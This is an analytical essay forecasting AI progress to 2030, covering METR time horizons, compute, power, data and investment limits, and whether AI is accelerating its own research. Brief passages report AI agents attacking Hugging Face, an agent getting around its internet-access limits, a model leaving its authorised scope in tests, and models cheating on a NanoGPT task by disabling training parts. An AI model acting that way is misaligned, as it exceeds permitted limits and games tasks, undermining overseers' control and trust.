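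There is a decent argument for fitting the trend only to recent models. The models of 2019 couldn't reason step by step or use tools the way current ones do, so their rate of improvement may be irrelevant now. But a short period contains few models, and a forecaster who picks the start date after seeing where the line bends will tend to exaggerate the bend.

METR's tasks may also account for part of the bend. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) compares each task's estimated difficulty for AI with how long the task takes people. Longer tasks were generally harder, but difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. It was therefore much easier for a model to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. GPT-4o had a horizon of about six minutes in May 2024, so a trend line that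 starts in 2024 includes part of this easy stretch and is probably too steep.

This can't explain the whole speed-up, because growth stayed fast after models left the easy stretch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of an hour in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours a year later. Those two points give a doubling time of a little over three months, or about four using the lower figure for Opus 4.6. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth.

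The same problem affects METR's study of Anthropic, which compared the company's recent progress with its progress between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low, in which case part of the reported acceleration is a return to normal.

For a 2030 forecast, a doubling time of four to seven months seems more defensible than one of 89 days. That range assumes neither a plateau, which the chart doesn't rule out, nor any further speed-up from AI doing its own research.

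### What would separate the two curves

A slowdown alone wouldn't show that AI is on an S-curve. If the doubling time rose from four months to seven and stayed there, progress would still be exponential. On an S-curve, the doubling time keeps getting longer, for example from four months to five, then eight, then 16. To tell the two apart, METR would need to measure at least two or three generations of models after the slowdown began.

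It would also need tasks several times longer than the best model can manage, since a saturated suite would produce a false plateau. Those tasks would need reliable human completion times. In January, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest.

ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given the hardest tasks to its strongest people, which could change the slope of the trend. If so, they would have finished faster than typical professionals, so the longest tasks would look shorter than they are, and steady progress could look like the start of a plateau. METR could check this by having the same people attempt both medium and long tasks, or by publishing enough data to show who did which tasks.

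Researchers could test the two-part model by running new models with reasoning turned off. If base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, the horizon without reasoning can never be more than about twice what it was then. Tenfold growth would refute that part of the model. If the horizon had barely grown, nearly all recent progress would have come from reasoning, and a slowdown in gains from reasoning would be much more worrying for people who expect the trend to continue.

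Records of real work would make a useful second series because they don't depend on METR's task suite. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' success rate on four-to-eight-hour research tasks rose from 13% in March to 35% in October, which doesn't look like a curve near its ceiling. Naam argues that the horizon at 80% success in OpenAI's data is growing much more slowly than it would on METR's trend. A slower exponential and an early S-curve would look much the same over seven months, so telling them apart would require OpenAI to keep publishing comparable figures through 2027 and 2028.

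## Whether compute, power, data and money can keep growing

Forecasters can't tell from a curve fitted to past models when growth will slow, but they can examine the supplies that growth depends on. The best documented of these is computing power, usually called compute.

### How capability has followed compute

Since 2010, developers have increased the compute used in the largest training runs four- to fivefold every year. Extending that trend in 2020 would have predicted the compute used in the largest run of 2024 fairly accurately, according to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind.

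Test scores have risen along with compute. On GPQA, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, models recently gained about 14 points for every tenfold increase in training compute. Across models with different designs, compute accounts for a little under half of the variation in scores. Better algorithms and data presumably account for much of the rest.

GPT-4.5, which many people took as evidence that scaling had stopped working, scored about 20 points higher on GPQA than GPT-4o. Epoch considers that roughly the gain to expect from its extra compute. A model can be on trend and still disappoint people, because each equal gain takes ten times as much compute as the one before. Epoch does accept the weaker claim that scaling still works but each increase in scale is harder to supply.

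### Epoch's extrapolation to 2030

Epoch measured how fast each input had grown, looked for reasons the growth might stop, and assumed it would continue where it found none. On this basis, the largest models of 2030 would take about 10^29 operations to train, 1,000 times as many as the largest models of 2025. That is about the same as the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

| Input | Growth per year | Nearest limit | When |
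|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for the largest training run | 4 to 5 times | One company's share of the world's AI chips | about 2028 to 2030 |
| Installed AI chips, by computing power | 2.3 times | Memory | shortage expected to widen in 2027 |
| Power for the largest run | 2.1 times | Getting about 10 gigawatts to a few sites | 2030 |
| Training text | 2.7 times | Stock of public human writing | between 2026 and 2030 |
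| Cost of training a frontier model | 2 to 3 times | Investors' patience | after 2028 on Epoch's estimate, possibly sooner |

Epoch found no single obstacle that would clearly stop the trend before 2030. It thought the most likely causes of a change were investors losing confidence, strict regulation, shortages of chips or power, and AI taking over much of the research. Its forecast for capabilities has so far been too cautious. It thought AI might solve FrontierMath as early as 2027, but declared the hardest tier saturated in September 2026. Its forecast for inputs looks less reliable.

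### Chips and memory

Most of the growth in training compute has come from running more chips at once. Longer runs also helped, but companies probably can't extend them much further, because a run that takes too long is overtaken by one that started later with better chips and algorithms. Epoch cites reports that runs have settled at around two months.

The remaining constraint is the supply of chips, which is growing more slowly than the compute used in the largest training runs. These runs have been able to outgrow the supply because a single run used only about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing power in 2025. If training compute keeps growing 4.5-fold a year while installed computing power grows 2.3-fold, that share would nearly double every year, reaching 19% in 2028, 37% in 2029 and 72% in 2030.

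No company is likely to own that many of the world's chips, let alone take them all away from paying customers. Epoch's figures suggest that growth in the largest runs will fall towards 2.3-fold a year before 2030 unless chip production speeds up, though Epoch doesn't draw this conclusion itself. If one run never took more than 10% of the total, the largest run of 2030 would use about 260 times as much compute as the largest of 2025, instead of 1,000 times. Test scores seem to track the logarithm of compute, and on that scale a 260-fold increase is still 80% of the projected one.

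AI chips also need fast memory to supply them with data. In April 2026 Samsung said the gap between supply and demand for AI memory would widen in 2027, according to Techzine's *Quarterly results* (2026). Shortages make spending a less reliable measure of compute, because some of the money pays for higher prices. Meta raised its spending plan that month partly because components had become more expensive, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* (2026).

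### Electricity

The largest training runs of 2025 drew more than 100 megawatts. If Epoch's trend continues, the largest runs in 2030 would need about 10 gigawatts, and only the largest power plants generate that much.

The world has enough electricity for AI to keep growing. Epoch's main projection puts all AI at about 1.2% of global demand in 2030, and a projection with faster growth puts it at 2.4%. Delivering gigawatts to a few places within a few years is harder. Companies can split a training run across several data centres, add solar panels and batteries, or burn gas on site without waiting for a grid connection. Epoch expects the largest runs to reach at least several gigawatts, but says that anything beyond the low gigawatts may be too hard to organise by 2030.

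Local opposition may delay data centres even where power is available. After the Democrats won the US midterm elections in November 2026, analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk around 30% of the US data-centre capacity expected to open in 2028, according to The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026). If US capacity would otherwise have doubled that year, losing 30% of the additions would still leave it growing 1.7-fold, which is a serious slowdown, but for one year in one country.

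### Human writing and its substitutes

Epoch estimates the stock of public human writing at between 10^14 and 10^15 tokens. Training sets have been growing by a factor of 2.7 a year, so the largest runs could use all of that text before 2030, and possibly before 2027.

One substitute for text is images, audio and video, which might make the public stock of data ten times as large or more. If training datasets keep growing 2.7-fold a year, a tenfold increase would last a little over two years. Video may also teach a model less about law or programming than text does.

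The other substitute is synthetic data, which models generate. Epoch cites an estimate that DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 on tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems with checkable answers, from which the model generated trillions of tokens of synthetic data. Synthetic data could remove the data limit for mathematics and code, but Epoch isn't sure how widely or for how long it will help.

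The earliest date in Epoch's range has arrived, and the best models kept improving through 2026. So either some human writing is left to train on or the substitutes for it work, at least for the skills that benchmarks cover. A shortage would probably appear first in the work that benchmarks cover least well.

### Money

Epoch thought investment was the largest uncertainty, and spending plans in 2026 have supported that view. In April, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend up to $725 billion on capital projects this year. By November, they planned to spend roughly $750 billion. Bank of America estimates that spending by the largest cloud companies could reach $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

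If the bank counts the same companies, that is a rise of about 55%. Three more years at that rate would bring spending to $4.3 trillion in 2030, roughly a seventh of today's US economy. Some economic models justify investment on that scale, but only if AI can do nearly all work. Anyone who expects less from AI should expect spending growth to slow well before 2030.

The companies are already running short of spare cash. Bank of America's figure implies they would spend about $163 billion more in 2027 than they bring in. Alphabet's free cash flow, the money left after its investments, fell to $9.07 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*. Microsoft's capital spending was below analysts' forecasts and about 30% higher than a year earlier, compared with a 49% increase in the first quarter. In the first nine months of the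 year, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle sold $218 billion of bonds.

Share prices then fell, and on 25 November the Nasdaq-100, an index of large, mostly technology companies, was briefly 20% below its record of 6 October. CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026) attributed the fall to the elections, inflation, proposed tariffs and worries about the share of construction that companies were financing with debt. The Business Times' *Nasdaq-100 slides into correction as AI doubts and inflation collide* (2026) reported that the index had recovered slightly by the end of the month, to about 17% below the record.

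OpenAI's sales added to the doubts. The Wall Street Journal put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below target, according to The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026). RTTNews' *Renewed AI Concerns Contribute To Significant Weakness On Wall Street* (2026) reports that the Journal attributed the shortfall largely to the weak reception of GPT-6.2. Axios, citing unnamed sources, had reported nearly $70 billion in September, so one of the figures is probably wrong or they count different things.

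The market fall is weak evidence about the largest companies' plans. In November 2025 investors were worried about the same spending, as Mint's *How much AI spending is too much?* described, and the companies went on to spend much more. The fall matters more for firms that build with borrowed money. The yield on the 2031 bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, rose to almost 18%, and few data centres could earn enough to justify borrowing at that rate.

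A cut in spending would also take time to affect AI models. In 2025, Epoch considered the clusters planned up to 2028 already priced in. If companies cut back in 2027, the effect would probably be greatest on the models released in 2028 and 2029.

### Ten more years

If training compute grew fivefold a year for ten years, it would rise by a factor of

5^10 = 9,765,625

If costs kept growing 2.5-fold a year, a training run that costs $500 million today would cost nearly $4.8 trillion in ten years. Cost growth therefore has to slow within the decade, and the question is how much that would slow AI down.

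Suppose capability rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. Suppose also that training compute has been growing fivefold a year and that better algorithms have made each unit of it go three times as far each year. If growth in training compute then drops to 1.5-fold and algorithms keep improving as before, the new pace as a share of the old one is

log(1.5 × 3) / log(5 × 3) ≈ 0.56

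So progress continues at 56% of its former pace. The table applies the same formula to other cases, starting from 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index and a time horizon that doubles every four months.

| Growth in training compute | Gain from algorithms | Pace of progress | ECI points a year | Horizon doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 3 times | 100% | 14 | 4 months |
| 2.3 times | 3 times | 71% | 10 | 5.6 months |
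| 1.5 times | 3 times | 56% | 8 | 7.2 months |
| 1.5 times | 2 times | 41% | 6 | 10 months |
| 1.5 times | 1.2 times | 22% | 3 | 18 months |

In the third row, METR's time horizon would again double about every seven months, its average rate since 2019. That would be a noticeable slowdown, but far from a plateau.

The weakest assumption is that algorithms keep improving at the same rate. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also need chips, and Epoch notes some evidence that algorithmic advances depend on growing compute. If so, a chip shortage slows algorithmic progress as well as hardware growth, as in the last two rows. In the third row, effective compute still grows about 3.4 million-fold in ten years, but hardware contributes only a factor of 58 and algorithms contribute a factor of 59,000. Nobody knows whether algorithms can improve that much.

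AI could also offset slower hardware growth by doing more of the research. To keep the old pace with hardware growing only 1.5-fold a year, algorithms would have to improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. METR found that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's recent acceleration, which leaves this possibility open. The calculation also treats all training compute as equally useful, which Toby Ord disputes.

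### Ord's argument about reinforcement learning

Ord's argument is about the two main ways companies have used extra compute since 2024: reinforcement learning and inference scaling (letting models reason for longer when they answer).

Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* uses charts that OpenAI published for o1 to compare the gains from reinforcement learning and inference compute. On a mathematics competition, 100 times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. The second gain is about half as large, so Ord estimates that it would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute to match 100 times more inference compute.

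Such increases were cheap only while reinforcement learning was a small part of the training bill. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, increasing it another tenfold raises the total bill from 2 units to 11, or 5.5 times as much. xAI suggested in July 2025 that Grok 4 had reached that point. Ord thought the other leading companies were close behind, and that cheap gains from reinforcement learning would end after roughly one more tenfold increase.

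Longer reasoning raises a different problem, because it adds to the cost of every use of a model. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord used a METR chart to estimate what agents cost per hour of human work replaced. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks that take a person 45 minutes, but about $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, which is what a human engineer costs. At the limit of its ability, o3 cost $350 an hour. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, but warned that the prices used for OpenAI's models might be too high.

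In February 2026, in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Ord said he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+", with only a little in 2026. He thought the boost to AI progress from more compute might be about half as strong in future, but he did not rule out new methods that would restore it.

### What Epoch and Redwood answered

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that the hardest tasks are expensive at first, but argues that their cost then falls. To score 27% on FrontierMath, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. Even with a higher price per token, the cost of reaching that score fell by two thirds in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. Epoch's rough estimate for AI in general is a five- to tenfold fall each year.

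At that rate, a task that costs 30 times too much when a model can first do it becomes affordable in one and a half to just over two years. So even if Ord is right about the best models at release, he could be wrong about what firms will be able to buy soon afterwards. Epoch warns that the decline in prices may slow, and that benchmarks probably overstate what small, cheap models can do.

Epoch also doubts the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis of its charts, and Ord had few data points. In one study at a much smaller scale, a better reinforcement learning method improved more than twice as fast with added compute as an older one.

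Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputes that the hourly cost is rising. It measured each frontier model at its own 50% time horizon and found that the cost of AI relative to human labour had not increased from one model to the next. With spending limited to 1/32 of the human cost, horizons still doubled about every three months. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that a week-long job costs more than an hour-long one when people do it too, so a model is relying on extra compute only if its cost rises faster than the human cost.

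Redwood's result is the strongest evidence against the claim about hourly costs. It doesn't refute the other half of Ord's case, because a company can sell cheap answers even if its next round of reinforcement learning costs five times as much as the last. Continued fast progress in 2026 doesn't refute him either, since he expected little slowing that year. If the horizon is still doubling every four months at the end of 2027, he will have been wrong about the timing, or researchers will have found something new to scale.

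### Slowing down on purpose

Companies can also slow AI development deliberately, and a forecaster who mistakes this for a technical limit will misjudge what comes next. In August 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August. The Press Trust of India reported that in September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around limits on its internet access. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

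These decisions affected release dates more than the trend in capabilities. GPT-6.2 Astra was out by early December, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, so customers waited perhaps two months longer for a new model. At 14 ECI points a year, a six-week pause means a loss of 1.6 points. The lasting loss may be smaller, because new chips keep arriving during the pause and the next run can be larger.

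Repeated delays are different because they lower the rate of progress. If a new generation of models arrives every four months, Anthropic's 14-day wait before using each one in its research would slow the company by about 10% at most. A long halt to building data centres could cause a much larger slowdown, as could the legal limits on self-improvement that Amodei proposed in November, depending on where lawmakers set them.

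OpenAI has suggested a measure that could help companies pace themselves, and has published it for its own base models over time. The measure is perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Outsiders could use such a record to see whether the underlying models were still improving while a company held back its products. They couldn't tell a pause in training from a technical limit unless companies also reported when they had paused and how many of their chips had stood idle.

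## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

If growth in computing power slows, AI companies can keep their current pace only by improving their algorithms faster, which they would most likely do by having AI do more of the research. METR's study at Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most detailed evidence on whether this has begun.

### What METR measured

METR's staff examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. According to the report's list, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, staff surveys, and data on training efficiency, training compute, headcount, code output and spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive and redacted parts of METR's full report, which originally ran to about 100 pages.

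METR had already disagreed with Anthropic in May, when it judged that the company had not adequately supported its argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research (METR, 2026).

The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The figure includes three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and Infobae explains that METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it covers newer models. The unreleased models matter a good deal because, as Mowshowitz concedes, someone looking only at public models could see one jump at Claude Mythos Preview and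 no lasting change of pace.

METR's overall estimate is double the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The narrower interval covers only the statistical uncertainty in one index, while this range also allows for the possibility that the index is misleading.

Rodriguez reports that METR repeated the analysis with different statistical methods, benchmarks and sets of models, and nearly every version gave a speed-up of about a factor of two. She also describes Toby Ord's objection that Claude Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, Ord gets a speed-up of only 1.4. METR is confident that training compute did not grow faster than before, but this doesn't fully answer Ord. Compute can grow at a steady average rate and still arrive in large steps,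 and one large step can make progress in a single year look unusually fast.

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of its evidence that Anthropic had left in the report. METR does say that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. That is a reason to give METR's estimate more weight than the chart alone would justify, but outsiders can't tell how much more.

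In a passage that uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, METR lists the main ways its estimate could be wrong. One is the possibly slow baseline. METR may also have overestimated the acceleration because AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, or underestimated it because AECI has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world impact. Mathematics is an example of the latter problem. Rodriguez notes that the rise in AI's mathematics scores has not sped up much, even though AI has begun to solve famous open problems.

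The baseline deserves more scrutiny than it has received. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in capability and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. More than half of METR's baseline period came before Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. Comparing that period with one made up entirely of reasoning models could therefore show an acceleration even if AI had done no research. However, the one-off jump falls within the baseline and makes earlier progress look faster, which would reduce any apparent acceleration. It is hard to say which effect is larger without the underlying scores.

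Anthropic's speed-up also looks smaller when METR compares the company with its rivals rather than with its own past. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that it tuned its models less closely to the tests than its rivals did. If it was catching up, part of the speed-up should disappear now that it has reached their level.

The exact figure has practical consequences for Anthropic, which sets its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" at a doubling of the pace. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from the company's private data. In the latest filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic acknowledged that it had crossed the threshold, based on the current pace and what it expects from its next models.

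### How much of the increase comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. The acceleration is the increase over the old pace, so a rise from 1 to 1.9 is an acceleration of 0.9. AI's part of it brings the pace to

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

This is the 1.7-fold speed-up that the AI Futures Project used in its November forecasts. Dividing the increase as a ratio instead gives 1.9^0.8, or 1.67, so the result depends little on the method and much more on the two inputs.

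| Overall speed-up | Speed-up from AI, if it causes half the increase | Speed-up from AI, if it causes 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (low end of METR's range) | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| 1.4 (Ord's reading) | 1.20 | 1.32 |
| 1.9 (AECI) | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 3 (high end of METR's range) | 2.00 | 2.60 |

METR has given little public support for the 80%. Rodriguez reports that METR thought a hiring spree, a large amount of new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but that none of them could explain why it lasted. Several researchers told METR that AI had greatly sped up work in their own area. One described finding promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks".

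The timing is also some evidence, since the acceleration began around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code for hours without help. But METR also thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, and AI's share of the acceleration was least certain in those months. The continued acceleration through 2026 is therefore better evidence than the timing.

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano argue that spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. METR had similarly expected that, given diminishing returns and dependence on compute, a clear acceleration would probably require some other input to grow a great deal, and would therefore be surprising.

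Heavy spending can explain an acceleration only if some input is growing faster than it used to. Doubling staff and chips every year helps to explain steady progress, but not a change of pace. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which leaves the input Tadepalli suspects, the chips that researchers use in experiments.

One input, the compute used to run AI for internal coding, has clearly grown faster. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute devoted to this had grown 100-fold in six months. Because this spending pays for research work done by AI, METR can attribute the past year's results to AI while an economist attributes them to spending, and both can be right.

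If the gains come mostly from better models, they should continue as models improve, but if they come mostly from running many more copies, they will slow once those copies take up a large part of the budget. OpenAI's 100-fold increase can't happen many times, because a share that has grown 100-fold must have started at 1% or less.

AI has probably sped up Anthropic's progress, and 1.7 is a reasonable central guess if METR read the redacted evidence correctly. A figure between 1.2 and 1.5 is easier to defend for readers who give no weight to evidence they can't see.

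### Why a faster researcher adds less than it seems

Anthropic staff gave much higher estimates of AI's effect in informal Slack polls. In October, those using the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. They had reported half that with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought.

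People outside Anthropic report smaller gains. In a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI had raised their speed by a factor of 3 and the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for things that weren't worth doing before. When asked the same question about different dates, respondents estimated that AI raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and predicted a factor of 2.5 for March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, possibly because they knew of earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

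Controlled trials would normally be the best way to check such claims, but they have become difficult to run. METR (2026) randomly assigned whether developers could use AI on each task. Developers increasingly withheld the tasks they expected AI to help with most, and some of the keenest AI users probably didn't take part. METR therefore thinks its estimate of the speedup is probably a lower bound. It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have deterred some people.

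Another approach is to count code. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, and said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR estimated what the eightfold figure implies for researchers, who do more than write code. Under several standard economic models, he found a gain of more than twofold from coding agents alone. He had to assume that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, which is doubtful for machine-written code, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

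Suppose the staff are right about the 12-fold gain. Anthropic's progress would still not be 12 times as fast, because research also needs chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a way to estimate the difference. Under standard assumptions, if a company divides its budget efficiently, the percentage by which a 1% increase in some input raises total research effort equals that input's share of spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models. With that share, doubling every researcher's output multiplies research effort by

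2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26

Better algorithms are also only part of progress. Suppose again that training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold. Algorithms then supply log 3 / log 15, or about 41%, of the growth in effective compute. If they improve 1.26 times as fast and compute grows as before, the overall pace becomes

0.59 + 0.41 × 1.26 ≈ 1.11

Doubling each researcher's output speeds up progress by only about a tenth. A 12-fold increase in that output raises research effort 2.3-fold, which makes progress about 1.5 times as fast.

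This is more compatible with METR's doubling than the 12-fold figure first suggests. But on these assumptions, researchers' output would have to rise about 20-fold to produce a 1.7-fold speed-up by itself. If researchers' work counted for half of research effort instead of a third, a seven- or eightfold rise would be enough. The estimate of a third also dates from before coding agents became common, and the rule is reliable only for small changes. If researchers spend much of their time waiting for chips, even a very large rise in their output could do little to speed up AI development.

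### When the loop would sustain itself

A company that keeps hiring people and buying chips can use AI to speed up its progress for years. Forecasts of an explosion in capabilities depend on a stronger condition that Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress would keep getting faster even if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing.

Suppose that in the future AI does all the research using a fixed set of chips, and it finds algorithms that double software efficiency, so the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Let r be the number of further efficiency doublings produced by each doubling of research effort. Progress accelerates if r > 1, with each doubling arriving sooner than the last. If r = 1, growth stays exponential, and if r < 1, progress slows.

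Experiments make the condition harder to meet, because AI researchers need chips to test their ideas and the number of chips hasn't changed. If AI researchers' work and chips each account for half of research effort, doubling the number of AI researchers raises effort by only 2^(1/2), or 41%, and r has to be above 2. Full automation of research is therefore not enough to produce an explosion. More efficient software may also let experiments run on fewer chips, which would lower the required r somewhat.

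Today people and AI share the work. For this case, Cunningham and colleagues arrive at a condition with three factors:

r × u × c > 1

Here r is the return to research, as before, and u is the proportional increase in research effort when models gain one ECI point. The factor c converts better software into ECI points. Based on Epoch's data, c is about 6.5, or 15 points for every tenfold gain in software efficiency.

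They take r to be about 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The loop then sustains itself only if u is above 1/6.5, or about 15%. From the productivity gains that engineers report, they estimate that u has been around 9% since coding agents appeared. The three factors then multiply to about 0.6, below the 1 needed for the loop to sustain itself.

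One year's threefold gain in software efficiency is worth about 7 ECI points. If each point raises research effort by 15%, a 7-point improvement raises it roughly threefold, the increase needed in the past to produce the next threefold gain. If each point raises it by 9%, the increase is only 1.9-fold, and without more people and chips, each year's improvement would be smaller than the one before.

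The authors call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and its result depends heavily on the growth rates used. The first row of the table is their own case. The second and third use two other published estimates of software progress, and the fourth assumes research effort has been growing fivefold.

| Growth in software efficiency per year | Growth in research effort per year | Value of u needed |
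|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 3-fold | 14% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 7% |
| 3-fold | 5-fold | 23% |

If software improves tenfold a year, the estimated 9% is enough and the loop already sustains itself. But the tenfold estimate doesn't fit well with the index used in the calculation. At 15 points for each tenfold gain, software alone would have added 15 points a year, but the best score has risen by only about 14 a year from software and training compute together. The fourth row is easier to believe, given how quickly OpenAI increased the compute it uses for AI coding. The 9% is also more likely to be too high than too low, because it relies on engineers' own reports of their productivity.

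Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is getting stronger but is not yet self-sustaining, though they don't rule out that it soon will be. With their central figures, it would have to become about 1.7 times as strong to sustain itself, while Ramez Naam estimated in September that it would have to become five to ten times as strong. The smaller gap could close within a few generations of models, but the larger one would probably need a change in how AI does research.

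METR's report doesn't settle which of them is closer. METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detail. Even if METR is right, its finding applies to a company that keeps adding chips. Anthropic could keep accelerating through 2027 and then slow down as soon as its chip supply stopped growing.

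The loop could also pass the threshold for a while and then fall back. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of training a model than with others, which would produce growth spurts. Suppose two necessary processes each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's computing needs to zero, overall efficiency would only double. Some parts also have natural limits. For example, if the software that controls the chips already uses 50% of their capacity, it can improve at most twofold.

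An experiment by METR gives an idea of how far AI gets without people. METR had models work on NanoGPT, a small language model that hobbyists and researchers compete to train as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that the models were better value than people only up to budgets in the low thousands of dollars, whereas people had put an estimated $250,000 worth of effort into the problem. An expert called one of GPT-5.5's optimisations the "coolest one" but thought most of the others were just adjustments to settings. The models also tried to cheat, for instance by switching off parts of the training just before the end.

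The newest models in that test were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so its results may understate what models in late 2026 can do. The results still fit what Anthropic's staff told METR, that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and rarely by contributing on its own.

Even a self-sustaining loop might improve only some of AI's abilities, as Tadepalli's objection about law and management implies. Cunningham and colleagues model this by separating the narrow abilities that help with AI research from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. The narrow abilities alone could meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration while most firms noticed little change.

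### The data that would decide it

Cunningham and colleagues list figures that they think AI companies could publish. The most useful would be the growth in software efficiency since 2024, the division of research spending between staff, experiments and running AI, and the share of technical advances that AI produced. Almost nothing is known about how research spending is divided, and Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much of it goes to running AI.

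Some of the gaps would be cheap to fill. A company could ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, with twice as much compute, and with both. If doubling the researchers alone added almost nothing, compute would be the bottleneck, and it would soon limit AI systems doing research too. The answers would still be opinions. Cunningham and colleagues would prefer the company to give teams randomly chosen numbers of researchers and amounts of compute, but that is expensive.

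A trial could measure u directly by comparing an older model with a newer one. A company would give similar teams the same research problem and the same number of chips, let half use this year's best model and the rest last year's, and record how long each team took to reach the same result. Models a year apart differ by about 14 ECI points, so the teams with the newer model should finish about 3.3 times as fast if each point adds 9% to research effort, and about seven times as fast if each adds 15%. A fairly small trial could detect that difference. Developers in METR's trial kept back their best tasks, but they would have less reason to do so in this one because nobody would have to work without AI.

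Comparable figures from other companies would help separate the effect of AI from the effect of catching up. If better AI is the main cause, companies with equally good models should be speeding up by similar amounts. OpenAI's data from November showed only a small increase in its pace, which counts somewhat against METR's explanation. A fair comparison would use the same index for every company and include unreleased models, since these made a noticeable difference at Anthropic.

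ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which McCandlish promises that Anthropic will publish its own analysis of its pace. The company's worry about helping competitors is a good reason to keep particular research methods secret. It is a much weaker reason to withhold a yearly figure for software efficiency or a breakdown of research spending, because rivals could not learn from either how Anthropic achieved its gains.

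## Whether test results carry over to real work

Most estimates of the pace of AI progress, including METR's estimate for Anthropic, start from test scores. Forecasters usually quote the length of task that a model completes half the time, a success rate few employers would accept from a person.

### From 50% to 80%

Suppose a model runs the same small risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. Its chance of finishing a task of length t is then

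p = 0.5^(t/h)

where h is the 50% time horizon. Setting p to 0.8 gives

t/h = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32

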